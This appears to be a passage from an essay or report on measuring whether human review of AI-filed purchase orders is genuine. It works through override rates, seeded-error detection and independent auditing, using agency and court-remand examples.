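Of the 15 wrong orders the agents file each hour, the software holds about 7.5. Reviewers open 6.9 of those in time and catch 4.8, of which the software stops 4.6. The system therefore stops 31% of wrong orders, although the company could truthfully advertise that reviewers open 92% of held orders on time. These figures would be more useful than a log of clicks to an organisation that has to prove its human review is genuine, as some of the new laws may require.

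Familiar measures can hide the problem. *Throughput*, the number of cases finished, goes up when reviewers stop reading. The Board decided 85,288 cases in 2018, 62% more than the 52,661 it decided in 2017, and still reported 94% accuracy. Either the judges became far more efficient without any loss of quality, or quality fell and the accuracy rate was too insensitive to show it.

The *override rate*, which is what AI teams often call the reversal rate, mixes up the quality of the AI with the quality of the reviewers. If a share $e$ of reviewed orders is wrong, reviewers catch a share $d$ of those and mistakenly block a share $f$ of the correct ones, the override rate is

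$$o = ed + (1-e)f$$

Suppose 12.5% of reviewed orders are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of those but also block 2% of correct orders. They override 10.5% of the orders they review. If the AI gets worse, so that 20% of orders are wrong, and the reviewers get tired and catch only 44% of them, the override rate is still about 10.5%. But wrong orders that reviewers approve have tripled, from under 4% of reviewed orders to 11%. The approval rate stays at about 89.5%, so it doesn't reveal the change either.

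Reid and colleagues list the override rate, the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each case, the share of cases passed upward and detection of seeded errors. Of these, only detection of seeded errors directly measures whether reviewers notice mistakes. The others are useful for noticing that something has changed.

### Who should do the measuring

The team that runs the queue shouldn't decide what counts as an error, because it can improve its results by narrowing the definition. Ho, Marcus and Ray describe an agency whose quality standard became more lenient although nobody officially changed it.

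Outsiders who test a review queue know less about the work than insiders, but they are more independent, since insiders may be judging colleagues or even their own superiors. A company can divide the task. Experienced reviewers can help write seeded cases and settle disputed ones, while someone who doesn't answer to the queue's manager, such as an internal auditor, decides what counts as an error, draws the samples and publishes the results.

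The Board's reform covers only part of this. A budget official who certifies the arithmetic will catch a wrong percentage but not a definition of error that leaves out most of what the court objects to. Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest comparing the measure with an outside result. If the court remands decisions that passed review at the same rate as unreviewed decisions, the agency may need a different standard. The purchasing company can use returned goods and disputed invoices as its outside result. If these are as common among orders its reviewers approved as among similar orders that skipped review, the company shouldn't be reassured by a high detection rate on seeded cases.
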